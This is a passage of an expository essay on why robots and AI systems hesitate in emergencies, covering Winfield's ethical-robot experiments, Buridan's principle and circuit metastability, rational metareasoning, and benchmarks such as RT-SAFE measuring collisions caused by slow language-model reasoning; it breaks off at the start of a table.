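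The vehicle had detected the water and at least tentatively recognised it. The filing fits three explanations of what happened next. The software's depth estimate may have been too uncertain to trigger a stop, in which case more frames or a closer look might have changed the outcome. The software may have identified the danger but responded too weakly, which would be incomplete action. Or the rule for fast roads may have been to slow down rather than stop, in which case the vehicle obeyed a bad rule. The word "potentially" in the filing's description of the water favours the first explanation. The defect was limited to faster roads, which favours the third, since stopping in fast traffic for a harmless puddle can itself cause a crash.

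As an interim remedy, starting on the day of the incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its vehicles away from fast roads at times and places where flooding was more likely. This approach relies on forecasts and maps and does not require a faster detector.

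## Hesitation between two duties

An AI system can hesitate when a safety rule requires two actions that it cannot take at the same time. If two people are about to fall and a robot can reach only one of them at a time, a rule against letting anyone come to harm is a reason to save both, but it doesn't determine whom to save first.

"Runaround", the Asimov story that the First Law comes from, describes a deadlock of this kind. Two engineers on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium from a pool where it could be damaged. They give the order casually, so it carries little weight, and Speedy has an unusually strong rule of self-preservation. Speedy approaches the pool until the danger outweighs the order, then retreats, and ends up circling at the distance where the two balance. The deadlock ends when one of the engineers puts himself in danger, because the First Law overrides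 both the order and self-preservation.

### Winfield's experiment

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, built a robot with a simple version of the First Law and then gave it two other robots to save. Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory in England, and his team used small wheeled robots called e-pucks in an arena of 220 cm by 180 cm. A 60 cm square of floor represented a hole. A computer sent the hole's position to one robot, A (for Asimov). A second robot, H, played the human. H drove straight ahead and steered around obstacles that its infrared sensors detected, but it had no information about the hole.

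A's rescue program, which the team calls a consequence engine, predicted the outcome of each action A could take. Every half second, it took the current positions and headings from a motion-tracking system and simulated the next 10 s for each of about 30 possible moves by A. A laptop could do this because the simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time. The engine assumed that H would continue in a straight line at its current speed.

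The program then scored the outcomes. In the team's worked example, 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision and 10 means a fall into the hole. If A stands still, it scores 0 and the human scores 10. If A drives into the human's path, both score 4. Under the rescue rule, A looks after itself unless its choice affects the human, in which case it picks the action that is least bad for the human. So A should cause the collision. On the real robots, the program scored each move by adding two values, one for moving towards A's own destination and a more heavily weighted one for moving towards any robot in predicted danger. When A came close, H's obstacle avoidance turned H away from the hole.

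With one robot to save, this worked in every run. In a typical run, A left its route after 4.0 s and intercepted H at 5.6 s.

The team then added a second stand-in for a human, H2. Both stand-ins started the same distance from the hole and drove towards it. Winfield's own account, also titled *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014), gives the results of 33 runs. In 16, A saved one of the two. In 3 it saved both, because the first rescue was quick and left just enough time for the other. In 14 it saved neither, although there was clearly time to save one.

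Those 14 runs are 42% of the total, but with so few runs the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 59%. The rate is also little guide to how often robots would hesitate elsewhere, since the team set up the tie on purpose. But the runs do show hesitation in a fairly pure form. In one that Winfield and colleagues show in snapshots, A had detected both dangers by 5.7 s, had not settled on either robot at 7.6 s, and had missed its chance with both by 10.5 s. The engine ran nine or ten times between 5.7 s and 10.5 s.

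### How re-deciding produced the switching

The engine kept no information from one run to the next. Suppose H starts a fraction of a second before H2, so the first simulation to show any danger shows only H falling. The pull towards H switches on and A turns that way. Half a second later, a new simulation shows both robots falling. With no record that a rescue is under way, the engine compares H and H2 from scratch. If a small difference in heading now favours H2, A turns round, and after another half second the balance may tip back. Each choice follows the rescue rule correctly, given the positions at that moment, but A uses up the available time turning.

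Winfield inferred this from the videos, and wrote that A starts towards one robot, notices the other and "changes its mind". When a reader objected that A had no mind to change, he agreed. But according to the paper, A tried to rescue both robots at once. Since the program added up its pulls, A may sometimes have headed for a point between the two. The paper doesn't give a formula for the pull, so nobody can recompute the sequence from it.

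An invented example shows how much time a robot can lose by switching between two people. The robot stands in a corridor with one person 30 cm to its left and another 30 cm to its right, and both will fall in 5 s. It moves at 10 cm/s and chooses a direction every half second, so it has ten moves of 5 cm and needs six to reach either person. Each wrong move uses up two, one to make it and one to undo it, so the robot can still reach someone after two wrong moves but not after three. If it tossed a coin before every move, it would reach someone in only 13% of runs, whereas if it tossed the coin once and kept to the result, it would reach someone every time, with 2 s to spare.

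Winfield's robot did much better than 13%, presumably because a head start for H still favoured H at the next refresh. Winfield and colleagues attribute all 19 runs in which A saved at least one robot to such accidental differences.

The lack of memory also helped A. The simulation never matched the real robots exactly, and H didn't drive in a perfectly straight line. A restarted the simulation from the robots' current positions every half second, which kept these errors from building up. This is partly why A was so reliable with a single robot to save. Deciding less often would have made A less accurate.

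### Winfield's objection to sticking with the first choice

In the slide set *Ethics for Autonomous Robots*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2015) attribute the robot's indecision to its being "in effect, memoryless". They consider having it remember its first decision and stick to it, but reject this fix as "just as bad: from indecision to uni-decision".

The slides don't explain why, but the worry is presumably that a robot that never reconsiders would keep driving towards H after H had turned away by itself, while H2 fell into the hole. For this experiment, though, "just as bad" seems too strong. There was time to save one robot in the 14 failed runs, so a rescuer that stuck to its first choice would probably have saved one in most of them. It could still have made the three double rescues if it was free to turn to the second robot once the first was safe.

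Another of the team's reasons for not breaking the tie was that ethicists, not engineers, should decide whom a robot saves first. That is a fair reason not to rank people, but a robot can break the tie without ranking anyone, either by finishing the rescue it has already started or by tossing a coin once. In Asimov's later novel *The Robots of Dawn*, which a reader quoted to Winfield, robots facing an exact tie choose at random and then keep to the choice.

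### What later implementations found

In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) rebuilt the dilemma in software so that they could use model checking, a technique that explores every possible run of a program. The world was a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. The robot could move to any square in one step, while each of two humans had a 50% chance per step of moving towards the hole. They proved that a human never fell if the robot had recognised the danger and had a safe path to that human.

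The robot didn't dither, probably because it finished every move within one step and so never had a half-completed rescue to abandon. But human 1 never fell, while human 2 fell in about 72% of cases. The robot's first move always took it to the same far corner, which put the hole between it and human 2 whenever both humans needed help. Nobody had chosen to prioritise human 1. Dennis and colleagues describe the difference as an artefact, and note that choosing at random among equally good first moves would have changed it.

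Alvarez, Berge and colleagues (2017), in *Implementing Asimov's First Law of Robotics*, used a grid in which the robot moved one tile at a time, at the same speed as the humans. They added two levels of danger, high for a human one tile from the lava and low for a human two tiles away. The robot went first to whoever was in higher danger, and in a tie it chose whichever human came last in the program's list.

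This rule always gives an answer, but the answer can change during a rescue. Suppose the robot is on its way to the first human on the list, who is in high danger, when the second also comes within one tile of the lava. Both are now in equal danger, and because the rule breaks ties in favor of the second, the robot turns around. Alvarez and colleagues illustrate a case in which the robot failed to save the second human, but they don't say whether switching caused the failure.

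Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) moved the approach to Nao humanoid robots, with one robot playing the human. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) notes that this version simulated only a sample of the possible actions, whereas the e-puck version simulated all of them. Because the experiments put only one human in danger, they could not produce a tie. So none of these three projects tested a repaired robot on the original physical dilemma.

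### Buridan's Principle

Buridan's ass, named after the fourteenth-century French philosopher Jean Buridan, starves midway between two equal bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer one. In *Buridan's Principle*, written in 1984, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport (2012) argues that the story illustrates a real physical limit.

The argument has three premises:

1. The options are discrete. The ass has to reach one bale or the other, and a place in between is no use to it.
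2. The choice depends on something that varies continuously, such as where the ass starts. Some starting points lead to one bale and some to the other.
3. The chooser is a physical mechanism that responds continuously. At any given time, a slightly different start makes only a slight difference to where the ass is.

It follows that no time limit, however generous, is long enough for every starting point.

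To see why, suppose the bales are at 0 and 1, the ass starts at $x$, and $A_t(x)$ is its position after time $t$. An ass that starts at a bale stays there, so $A_t(0) = 0$ and $A_t(1) = 1$. By the third premise, the graph of $A_t(x)$ against $x$ is an unbroken line from height 0 to height 1. It must pass through height ½, so some starting point leaves the ass exactly halfway between the bales at time $t$. Starting points close to that one also leave it near the middle, so the undecided cases form a range rather than a single point.

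Waiting longer narrows the range of starting positions that leave the ass undecided, but never eliminates it. For example, an ass might stand between two bales, each 1 m from the midpoint, and double its distance from the midpoint every minute. If it starts 1 mm off centre, it reaches a bale after about 10 minutes. If it starts a thousandth of a millimetre off centre, it takes about 20 minutes, and a millionth of a millimetre off, about 30. Each extra ten minutes cuts the undecided range by a factor of about 1,000.

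Lamport's modern example is a driver who stops at an unguarded level crossing and must either cross before the train or wait for it. A driver who arrives very early is on the far side when the train comes, and one who arrives after the train has passed was still on the near side. By continuity, some arrival times in between leave the car on the track when the train comes. In practice, such a driver starts, brakes and starts again. Lamport suspects that this indecision causes real accidents, but he says nobody knows how many, partly because investigators don't look for it.

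The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which no experiment can establish because no measurement is precise enough to prove that a response is continuous. Lamport defends it as something physicists generally require of a meaningful theory. In *On the Glitch Phenomenon*, Lamport and Palais (2017) formally derive the same limit from continuity. For electronic circuits, *Latch Based Design for Fast Voltage Droop Response* (2025) credits Marino with proving that no design can rule out indecision in an element with two stable states. Lamport's practical conclusion is only that a decision may, on rare occasions, take far longer than anyone expected.

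Removing the first premise doesn't always help either. An aircraft can pass a balloon in any direction, above, below or to the side, so its options are not discrete. Lamport shows that some starting positions still lead to a collision if the aircraft can't stop. A car heading for a tree can avoid hitting it by slowing down smoothly as it gets closer, though it may then stand in front of the tree for a long time.

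### Four ways around it that don't quite work

A digital computer can compare two stored numbers in a known number of steps. Lamport agrees that this is consistent with the principle, because the stored voltages fall into two well-separated ranges. The problem arises at the computer's inputs, where a circuit has to turn a continuous signal into a 0 or a 1. A camera reading can fall on the boundary between them, or a button press can arrive just as the processor checks for it. The circuit may then produce a voltage in between, such as 2.5 volts where 0 means no and 5 means yes. One part of the machine may read this as yes and another as no.

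Conflicting readings of the same signal can be worse than a delay. *Metastability and Synchronizers* (Ginosar, 2011) opens with a spacecraft that burned out its power supply in a ground test. Two parallel circuits had read an ambiguous signal differently, and as a result too many units switched on at once.

Noise does not always break a tie between two choices. Tiny vibrations stop anyone from deliberately balancing a ball on a knife edge, but Lamport argues that they don't stop a ball from balancing there by accident. If the ball arrives at a random position, a random nudge is as likely to push it towards the balance point as away from it. In Winfield's arena, noise settled the choice in 19 runs and left 14 unsettled.

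Tossing a coin when the choice is too close to call doesn't solve the problem, because the chooser must still decide whether it is too close, and that again depends on a continuous input. In his history of the paper, also called *Buridan's Principle*, Lamport mentions a 2008 *New York Times* article that proposed settling very close elections by coin toss to avoid lawsuits over the exact count. Candidates would presumably sue instead over whether the result was close enough for a coin toss. Always tossing a coin would avoid the problem, but it would mean ignoring the evidence. A robot that did this would go towards the wrong person half the time even when only one person was in danger.

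*Let a timer force the choice.* A timer has to establish whether a decision has already arrived, and a decision can arrive just as the timer runs out. Lamport's general reply to such schemes is that they push the problem back one level. This is correct, but in practice it gives up very little, because the second level inherits only the rare cases that the first level failed to settle. (How long the limit should be is a separate problem, which depends on the deadline and on what happens when time runs out.)

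### How quickly indecision fades

Engineers call a circuit metastable when it hovers between 0 and 1. Ginosar compares this to a golf ball that stops on top of a ridge, where the slightest disturbance will send it down one side. Like the ass that keeps doubling its distance from the midpoint, the voltage moves away from balance exponentially. If the circuit is undecided at time 0, the probability that it is still undecided after a time $t$ is

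$$P(\text{undecided at } t) = e^{-t/\tau}$$

where $\tau$ is a time constant that depends on the circuit, its temperature and its supply voltage.

One of Ginosar's examples has a poor time constant of 100 picoseconds, caused by low voltage and high temperature. (A picosecond is a trillionth of a second.) The circuit becomes undecided about 200 times a second. The designer chooses how long it has to settle before other circuits use its output:

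| Time allowed | Chance that an undecided case is still undecided | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 nanosecond | 1 in 22,000 | 2 minutes |
| 2 nanoseconds | 1 in 490 million | 4 weeks |
| 3 nanoseconds | 1 in 11 trillion | 1,700 years |

(Ginosar rounds the last column to a minute, a month and 1,000 years.) Two extra nanoseconds raise the time between failures from about a minute, which makes the circuit useless, to about 1,000 years, so the circuit will almost certainly not fail in its owner's lifetime. With a good time constant of 10 picoseconds, one nanosecond gives about $4 \times 10^{29}$ years between failures.

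Waiting works only if there is enough time, and sometimes even nanoseconds are too long. In *Experimental Verification of Fast Voltage Droop Correction Circuits*, Srinivas, Jones and colleagues (2026) deal with sudden drops in a chip's supply voltage that can cause errors within a few clock cycles. A standard circuit would take several cycles to determine whether a drop had begun. Theirs slows the clock without waiting to find out. An ambiguous reading may produce a normal cycle, a fully lengthened one or something in between, and the design keeps all of these within safe limits. On a test chip, ambiguous input voltages gave the expected clock signals, although Srinivas and colleagues could not confirm that the circuit was metastable during the tests. *Codes for Metastability-Containing Addition* (2026) describes the general strategy as containing the uncertainty instead of resolving it.

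Another approach is to prepare for both answers. *Metastability-Containing Circuits* (2016) proposes computing the results for 0 and 1 in parallel while the undecided bit settles, then selecting one. Similarly, when both rescues begin with the same movement, a rescue robot could start that movement before choosing between them.

### Why Winfield's robot was not up against Lamport's limit

In the 14 failed runs, A's computer made a definite choice at every refresh, but successive choices disagreed. These failures don't demonstrate Buridan's Principle. Half a second is five billion time constants of even the poor circuit in the table, so the chance that electronic indecision delayed any of A's choices was effectively zero. A design that remembered the previous choice could have prevented the disagreement. Lamport's limit would still apply to the repaired robot, but it would be far less likely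 to cause a failure than a flat battery.

The whole robot, including its wheels and scoring rule, can still behave like a very slow arbiter, with a time constant of seconds. The exponential decay applies only if the tie is unstable, meaning that a small move towards one option leads to further moves the same way. Speedy's tie was stable because each step towards the pool strengthened the push away from it, so neither waiting nor a random nudge would have freed the robot.

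A badly designed score can create the same trap for a rescuer. Suppose the pull towards H disappears as soon as A moves into H's path, because the simulation now shows H turning away in time. Only H2 still appears to be in danger, so A leaves to help H2, which puts H in danger again. This may have contributed to the switching in Winfield's arena, though the published description doesn't show whether it did.

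### Commitment, hysteresis and fixed priority

*Commitment* means choosing once and carrying the choice through. In the corridor, it saves somebody in every run where both people stay in danger. It fails when the situation changes. Suppose the robot has set off to the left and, after 1 s, the person on the left steps back to safety. The robot is then 40 cm from the other person and could reach them exactly at the 5 s deadline. A fully committed robot continues to the left and arrives at 3 s. That leaves 2 s to cover the 60 cm to the second person, who falls.

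The robot can avoid most of this harm by dropping its commitment to a person once that person is safe or it can no longer reach them in time. Both conditions rely on uncertain predictions. If the prediction that someone is safe keeps changing, the robot will start switching again, so it should wait until the prediction has held for a few refreshes before moving on, though this also takes time.

*Hysteresis* means switching only if the new option is better by a clear margin. For example, a thermostat may turn the heating on at 19 °C and off at 21 °C so that it doesn't keep switching around 20 °C. It makes sense for a rescue robot to compare time to spare, meaning how long before each person's fall it would reach them. This measure already favours continuing in the same direction, because after one move to the left, the person on the left is 1 s closer than the person on the right.

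The margin has to be larger than the noise and smaller than the differences that matter. If each estimate in the corridor can be off by 0.2 s, the comparison can be off by 0.4 s, so a margin of 0.5 s stops noise from causing a switch. Suppose that after the first move to the left, a new reading shows that the person there will fall at 2.5 s, half a second before the robot can arrive. The robot could still reach the person on the right with 1 s to spare, so switching is better by 1.5 s. With the 0.5 s margin the robot switches and saves that person, but with a 2 s margin it continues left, arrives too late and loses both people.

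*Fixed priority* means ranking the options in advance, for example always helping the person on the left first. It is the simplest repair to check but also the easiest to get badly wrong. A robot that follows the ranking blindly will drive towards a person it cannot reach while ignoring one it can. It can also hesitate, because it still has to decide whether the person on the left is in danger, and if that detection switches on and off, the robot keeps changing direction. Lamport considers the extreme version, in which a driver at a railway crossing always waits for the train. This removes the decision, but no driver will wait for a train that is an hour away.

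A ranking may also favour somebody unintentionally, as with human 2 in the model-checked grid or the last name in a program's list. A ranking does much less damage if it is used only to break ties, but a random draw can break them without always sacrificing the same person. For a robot like Winfield's, the best design is probably hysteresis on time to spare, so that the robot changes target only when the difference exceeds a set margin, with one random draw if the first comparison is level. The robot would still reconsider every half second, which kept its single rescues accurate, but noise alone would not make it turn round.

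## Thinking for too long

Winfield's robot made each choice within half a second but lost time by switching between choices. A system can also hesitate without switching, if computing one good answer takes longer than the emergency allows. Language models have made this more common because they usually give better answers when they write out more reasoning first, which can take a minute.

### What another second of thinking is worth

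More deliberation helps only as long as the expected improvement in the decision exceeds the expected loss from acting later. Computer scientists call the difference the value of computation. For a computation $c$, such as simulating one more option, it is

$$\text{VOC}(c) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_a U(a \mid b')\right] - \max_a U(a \mid b) - \text{cost}(c)$$

Here $b$ is the system's current belief, $b'$ is its belief after the computation $c$, and $U(a \mid b)$ is the expected value of action $a$ given $b$. This version assumes that the system acts immediately after $c$. The system should stop computing and act when no computation has a positive value. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies this rule to language models.

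A computation does not help if no result could change the choice. A vehicle that should brake for either a person or a cow does not need to work out which is ahead.

Subtracting a penalty for delay makes sense when delay does the same harm whatever the system decides. In an emergency, delay also makes the right action less likely to work, so it is more natural to multiply the chance of choosing correctly by the chance of still being in time.

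Suppose a robot in a chemical plant detects a gas leak and has time to close only one of two valves before the gas ignites. A guess picks the right valve half the time, and each second of computing halves the chance of error. The robot doesn't know when the gas will ignite, but every moment within a certain window is equally likely.

| Thinking time | Picks the right valve | Succeeds, 10 s window | Succeeds, 4 s window | Succeeds, 2 s window |
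|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 s | 75% | 68% | 56% | 38% |
| 2 s | 88% | 70% | 44% | 0% |
| 3 s | 94% | 66% | 23% | 0% |
| 4 s | 97% | 58% | 0% | 0% |

If the robot has a 10 s window to prevent the fire, it should stop thinking after 2 s. A third second of thinking would raise its accuracy from 88% to 94% but lower its chance of preventing the fire. With a 4 s window it should stop after 1 s, and with a 2 s window it should guess.

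Much of the loss comes from not knowing the deadline. In the 10 s window, the deadline is 5 s away on average. With a known deadline of exactly 5 s, the robot could compute until then and succeed 98% of the time, compared with 70% when the deadline is unknown.

*Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, written in 1987 by the computer scientist Eric Horvitz (2013), works through a medical version of this problem. An automated system in an intensive-care unit has to decide whether to give a costly treatment to a patient with breathing trouble. It estimates the probability of a certain condition by running random simulations, and the estimate becomes more precise the longer they run. Meanwhile, the patient is short of oxygen. Horvitz multiplied the value of the estimate by a discount factor that falls from one towards zero over time. The product rises, peaks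 and then falls, and the system should stop simulating at the peak.

Greater urgency can change which method is best, as well as how long to run it. When the patient's oxygen drops, a cruder method that improves faster at the start overtakes the simulations. When blood pressure suddenly collapses, a stored rule that needs almost no computing may beat both. The same happens with the valves. A stored rule that is right 65% of the time loses to 2 s of computing in the 10 s window but beats any amount of computing in the 4 s window. (Horvitz drew the medical curves to illustrate the argument and did not measure them.)

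Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the general theory in the early 1990s and called it rational metareasoning, meaning reasoning about how to reason. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) explains that their full definition counts the benefit of a computation together with that of the best computations that could follow it. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) applies the theory to agents that operate graphical interfaces, where taking another look at the screen or calling a tool also takes time.

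### Answers that are ready at any moment

An anytime algorithm always has a usable answer, which it improves for as long as it runs. The intensive-care simulation is an example, because it has a rough estimate after a few samples and a better one after a thousand. If an alarm interrupts the simulation, the system can act on the latest estimate.

Computer scientists had mostly studied how long a method takes to finish, as if an unfinished result were worthless. Horvitz argued that the value of a result should instead decline gradually as the available time shrinks. This makes an unknown deadline much less dangerous, because a system that runs out of time a second early gets a slightly worse answer instead of none.

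Some methods give no answer until they finish, but their running time can be set in advance. A designer can turn such a method into an anytime algorithm by running it for 1 s, then 2 s, then 4 s and so on, and keeping the last finished answer. Restarting wastes time, though. If the emergency interrupts just before the end of the 4 s run, almost 7 s have passed and the best available answer comes from the 2 s run. As the runs get longer, the time passed in the worst case approaches four times the length of the last finished run.

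A language model that reasons before choosing an action is not an anytime algorithm, which can give a usable answer whenever it is stopped. If somebody stops the model halfway through its reasoning, it may have no action to carry out. Asking it for a quick answer before a considered one would help, but the model would have to repeat some work.

But an anytime algorithm can still give an out-of-date answer. If it spends 5 s refining a plan from a single camera image, the finished plan will be based on where the pedestrians were 5 s earlier.

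### Deciding how long to think also takes time

To apply the formula, the valve robot must estimate how much another second of thinking would improve its choice. Making that estimate also takes time, so the robot should first work out whether the estimate is worth making, and so on. Horvitz noted in 1987 that designers have to limit this higher-level reasoning from outside to avoid an infinite regress.

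A system that controls its thinking time perfectly can do worse than one that doesn't control it at all. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) points out that choosing the best sequence of computations is itself intractable. If the underlying reasoner is already good, a system with perfect control will often reach the same decision but take longer. A little control can work better than either perfect control or none.

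The usual shortcut is to look one step ahead, treating each computation as if it were the last before acting. This can make a system stop too early. Suppose the valve robot favours the left valve so strongly that it would take two sensor checks, both favouring the right valve, to change its choice. One check alone could not change it, so a robot using the shortcut estimates the value of each check as less than zero and closes the left valve, even if doing both checks would have been worthwhile.

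*Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (2021) treats the division of time between planning a computation and running it as something to optimise. Engineers can do much of that work before any emergency. For example, they could store the best thinking time for each kind of leak, so that the robot only has to look it up. The regress of reasoning about reasoning does little harm if each level takes far less time than the one below, as when a one-millisecond lookup controls 2 s of computing. A hard cap on reasoning time is the simplest rule of this kind.

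### A city that keeps moving

An action is stale if the observation it was based on no longer matches the world when the system acts. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s covers 8 m in 6 s and 27 m in 19 s, so a path that was clear in the last image may be blocked by the time a model chooses it. Delay can also cause harm if somebody walks into the machine while it is still computing.

*RT-SAFE* (Xu, Ren et al., 2026) measured both effects in a simulated city. It tested eight vision-language models (language models that also take images as input), including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Grok 4.6. Each model steered a delivery robot along 36 routes on five maps, with instructions to avoid collisions, stay on pavements and crossings, and obey traffic lights. At each step, the model received images from the robot's camera and a text description of its position and next waypoint. It then chose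 one of 16 actions: a move of 1 to 4 m, a turn, or a wait of up to 3 s.

In one mode the simulator paused the city while the model computed, and in the other the city kept running. It always ran while the robot acted. In the hardest setting, which had the most pedestrians and other moving objects, the eight models made 288 runs in each mode:

| Average over eight models, hard setting | City paused | City running |
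|---|---|---|
| Reached the destination | 91.3% | 94.1% |
| Reached it without a collision, hazard or traffic violation | 19.8% | 0.7% |
| Collisions per run | 3.3 | 40.7 |
| … while the robot acted | 3.3 | 6.4 |
| … while the model computed | 0 | 34.3 |
| Decisions per run | 46.4 | 59.7 |
| Response time per decision | 17.3 s | 18.9 s |

The completion rate is a very poor measure of safety here, because a collision with a vehicle ends the run but a collision with a pedestrian doesn't. All 25 failures in the paused city and all 17 in the running city were vehicle collisions. Runs had no time limit, only a limit of three decisions per metre of route, so a model was not marked down on completion for computing slowly.

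About 84% of the collisions in the running city happened while the model was computing and the robot stood still. The averages for the individual models imply roughly 19 minutes of computing per run, compared with one to two minutes of movement and recovery from collisions. By these estimates, collisions were more frequent during action (one every 10 to 16 s) than during computing (one every 33 s), but most happened during computing because it took up most of the run.

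Performance in the paused city poorly predicted performance in the running one. Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines Lab, had the fewest collisions in the paused city, at 1.2 per run, but had 36.6 in the running city. Claude Fable 5.1 had the fewest in the running city, at 18.9, and took 5.8 s per decision, compared with Inkling's 31.2 s. Across all difficulty levels, response time multiplied by the number of decisions accounted for 93% of the variation in collisions between models. Eight models are too few to make that figure very reliable, and Xu and colleagues don't claim that it establishes a cause.

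The two modes also differed in their instructions. In the running city, the instructions warned that longer moves increase the risk, and models chose 4 m moves about half as often as in the paused city. This caution may have caused more collisions, because covering 4 m in 2 m moves takes twice as many decisions, and the robot stands in people's way during each one. But the extra decisions explain only a small part of the result, since at the same rate of collisions per decision, 46.4 decisions would still have produced about 27 collisions during computing.

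### Would a pedestrian walk into a standing robot?

Thirty-four collisions per run is suspiciously high for a robot that is standing still, since most people walk around a parked object. Xu and colleagues say the pedestrians are scripted and walk at varied speeds, but not whether they steer around the robot.

The collision counts suggest that pedestrians in RT-SAFE don't reliably give way, but papers on the underlying software don't settle whether they do. *SimWorld* (Ren, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025), which presents the simulator that RT-SAFE runs on, claims that simulated agents maintain personal space. *SimWorld-Robotics* (Zhuang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a lightweight model for a sister platform, in which pedestrians turn gradually towards their goals.

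If real pedestrians always walked around a standing robot, the collisions that happen while it computes would disappear. Keeping the city running during that time would then about double collisions, from 3.3 to 6.4 per run, instead of raising them twelvefold as Xu and colleagues report. The smaller increase is better evidence that stale actions are dangerous, because it doesn't depend on people bumping into a stationary object. But some of it may come from pedestrians who were already pressed against the robot when it started to move.

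The simulator can count sustained contact as several collisions, so one pedestrian pushing against the robot may account for several of the 34.

Whether standing still counts as a failure also depends on the safety rule. A robot that must not hit anyone arguably complies by standing still, even if somebody walks into it. The RT-SAFE robot had to avoid collisions, so it needed to move out of the way. Some of its failures were hesitation, because the last image already showed the pedestrian but the model was still choosing a response. Others were late detection, because the model received no new images while it computed and so could not detect someone who appeared after it had started. Deliberation caused the delay in both cases, but the published counts don't separate them.

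In real traffic, a robot that stops for 19 s in the middle of a crossing may still be there when the light changes. RT-SAFE provides no evidence that such stops made vehicle collisions more common. There were fewer of these collisions in the running city, but the counts are small.

### Better decisions, more collisions

Xu and colleagues then raised each model's reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much it reasons before answering. Collisions during action fell from 6.4 per run at the default settings to 5.9 at the highest, but collisions during computing rose from 34.3 to 56.1, so the total rose from 40.7 to 62.0.

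The extra reasoning almost doubled the computing time, from about 19 to 36 minutes per run, while the rate of collisions per minute of computing fell only slightly. The robot still needed about 58 decisions on average to reach its destination, compared with about 60 before, so better decisions did not make up for the extra time. Claude Fable 5.1, for instance, advanced 1.88 m per decision instead of 1.69 m, but took 51.9 s per decision instead of 5.8 s.

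Claude Sonnet 5 shows the trade-off most clearly:

| Reasoning effort | Time per decision | Collisions during action | Collisions during computing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.5 s | 24.3 | 13.9 | 38.2 |
| High (default) | 5.2 s | 8.9 | 12.0 | 20.9 |
| Maximum | 24.2 s | 1.8 | 44.7 | 46.6 |

The total number of collisions is lowest at the middle effort setting, as Horvitz's argument predicts. Going from low to high effort adds less than 2 s per decision and prevents about 15 collisions during action. Total computing time stays about the same because the robot needs 55 decisions instead of 81. Going to maximum effort prevents another 7 collisions during action but adds 33 during computing. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol also did best at their middle settings, but the other five models had the fewest collisions at low effort.

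Collisions during action fell on average, but this result is fragile. They fell for five models and rose for three, more than doubling for GPT-6 Astra, from 8.0 to 17.0 per run. Each result comes from a single run of each route, and when Xu and colleagues repeated eight routes with different pedestrians at default effort, some models' collision counts varied a lot.

Whether the extra reasoning was worthwhile also depends on how serious each kind of collision is. On average, it prevented about 0.5 collisions while the robot was acting and added about 22 while it was computing. It would therefore be worthwhile only if a pedestrian bumping into a standing robot did less than about a fortieth of the harm of a robot running into a pedestrian. That could be true of a light robot on a wide pavement. The lost time would matter much more for a machine that must act to prevent harm, such as the valve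 robot.

### Training a model to act under a delay

RT-SAFE can also provide training data. Xu and colleagues used it to train Qwen3.5-4B, a small vision-language model, with offline reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from recorded runs which actions lead to high rewards. The first recordings came from a hand-written planner that had access to pedestrians' true positions and speeds, and the trained model then produced more.

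The reward favoured progress and penalised collisions, with a collision during computing costing half as much as one during action. Every decision took 3 s. On two maps that the model had not seen in training, the results were as follows:

| Method | Reached the destination | Collisions per 100 m | Progress per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 25.0% | 17.8 | 0.62 m |
| Imitating the planner | 87.5% | 6.7 | 2.08 m |
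| Reinforcement learning, planner's runs | 78.1% | 3.7 | 3.25 m |
| Reinforcement learning, planner's and own runs | 87.5% | 2.0 | 2.94 m |

The best version had about one-ninth as many collisions per 100 m as the untrained model. Part of the gain must come from needing fewer decisions. At 2.94 m per decision, the best version needs about 34 decisions and 102 s of computing to travel 100 m, compared with 161 decisions and 484 s for the untrained model. The model learned to act well despite a known delay, not to think faster, since the delay was fixed. The test used the easy setting and only 16 routes, each run twice, so it provides little evidence about how training would affect the larger models in dense crowds.

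Imitation also caused hesitation. At crossings with traffic lights, the imitating model rated waiting only slightly higher than walking. When it always took the higher-rated action, it sometimes waited forever, and it reached only 34.4% of destinations. When it chose at random in proportion to the ratings, it reached 87.5%.

### Three clocks in Realtime-Bench

In RT-SAFE, slow thinking rarely stopped a robot from finishing its task. The 50 game and web tasks of *Realtime-Bench* have time limits and opportunities that disappear, so a late action often means failure. Tang and colleagues ran them under three clocks. With the wall clock, the environment runs for as long as the model really takes to respond. With the paused clock, it stops during the response. The token clock charges for the amount of text a model generates, counted in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In the main tests,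 64 tokens cost one simulated second, so a response of $n$ tokens takes effect after

$$\Delta t = \frac{n}{64} \text{ seconds}$$

This removes the advantage of a fast server while still penalising long deliberation. At high reasoning effort, two of the stronger models completed these shares of the tasks:

| Clock | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Paused | 70% | 70% |
| Token | 30% | 34% |
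| Wall | 14% | 24% |

At low effort, Claude Opus 5 completed 30% of tasks when it could generate 32 tokens per simulated second, 44% at 64 tokens, 56% at 128, and 62% when generating tokens took no simulated time. Faster servers would therefore close only part of the gap.

When models were timed by the wall clock, GPT-6 Astra did best of the 12, scoring 44% in its best run. At high effort, it succeeded in all three attempts on only 36% of the tasks. The lower figure is more relevant to emergencies, which seldom allow a second attempt.

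More reasoning helped all six models tested with the paused clock. Averaged over three runs with the wall clock, six of the nine models with an adjustable effort setting did worse at high effort than at low, by about 3 to 7 percentage points, and the other three did better by about one point. In a game of Gomoku with 10 s per move, Gemini 3.8 Flash noted the limit in its reasoning but kept rechecking coordinates until 12.5 s had passed. Rechecking was unlikely to change the move, so it had almost no value even before the time ran out.

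### Where the benchmark's categories differ from the three failures

The automated judge that assigned causes to 2,326 failed runs followed written definitions. They overlap with late detection, hesitation and incomplete action only in part:

| Category in Realtime-Bench | What it covers | Share of failures | Closest failure here |
|---|---|---|---|
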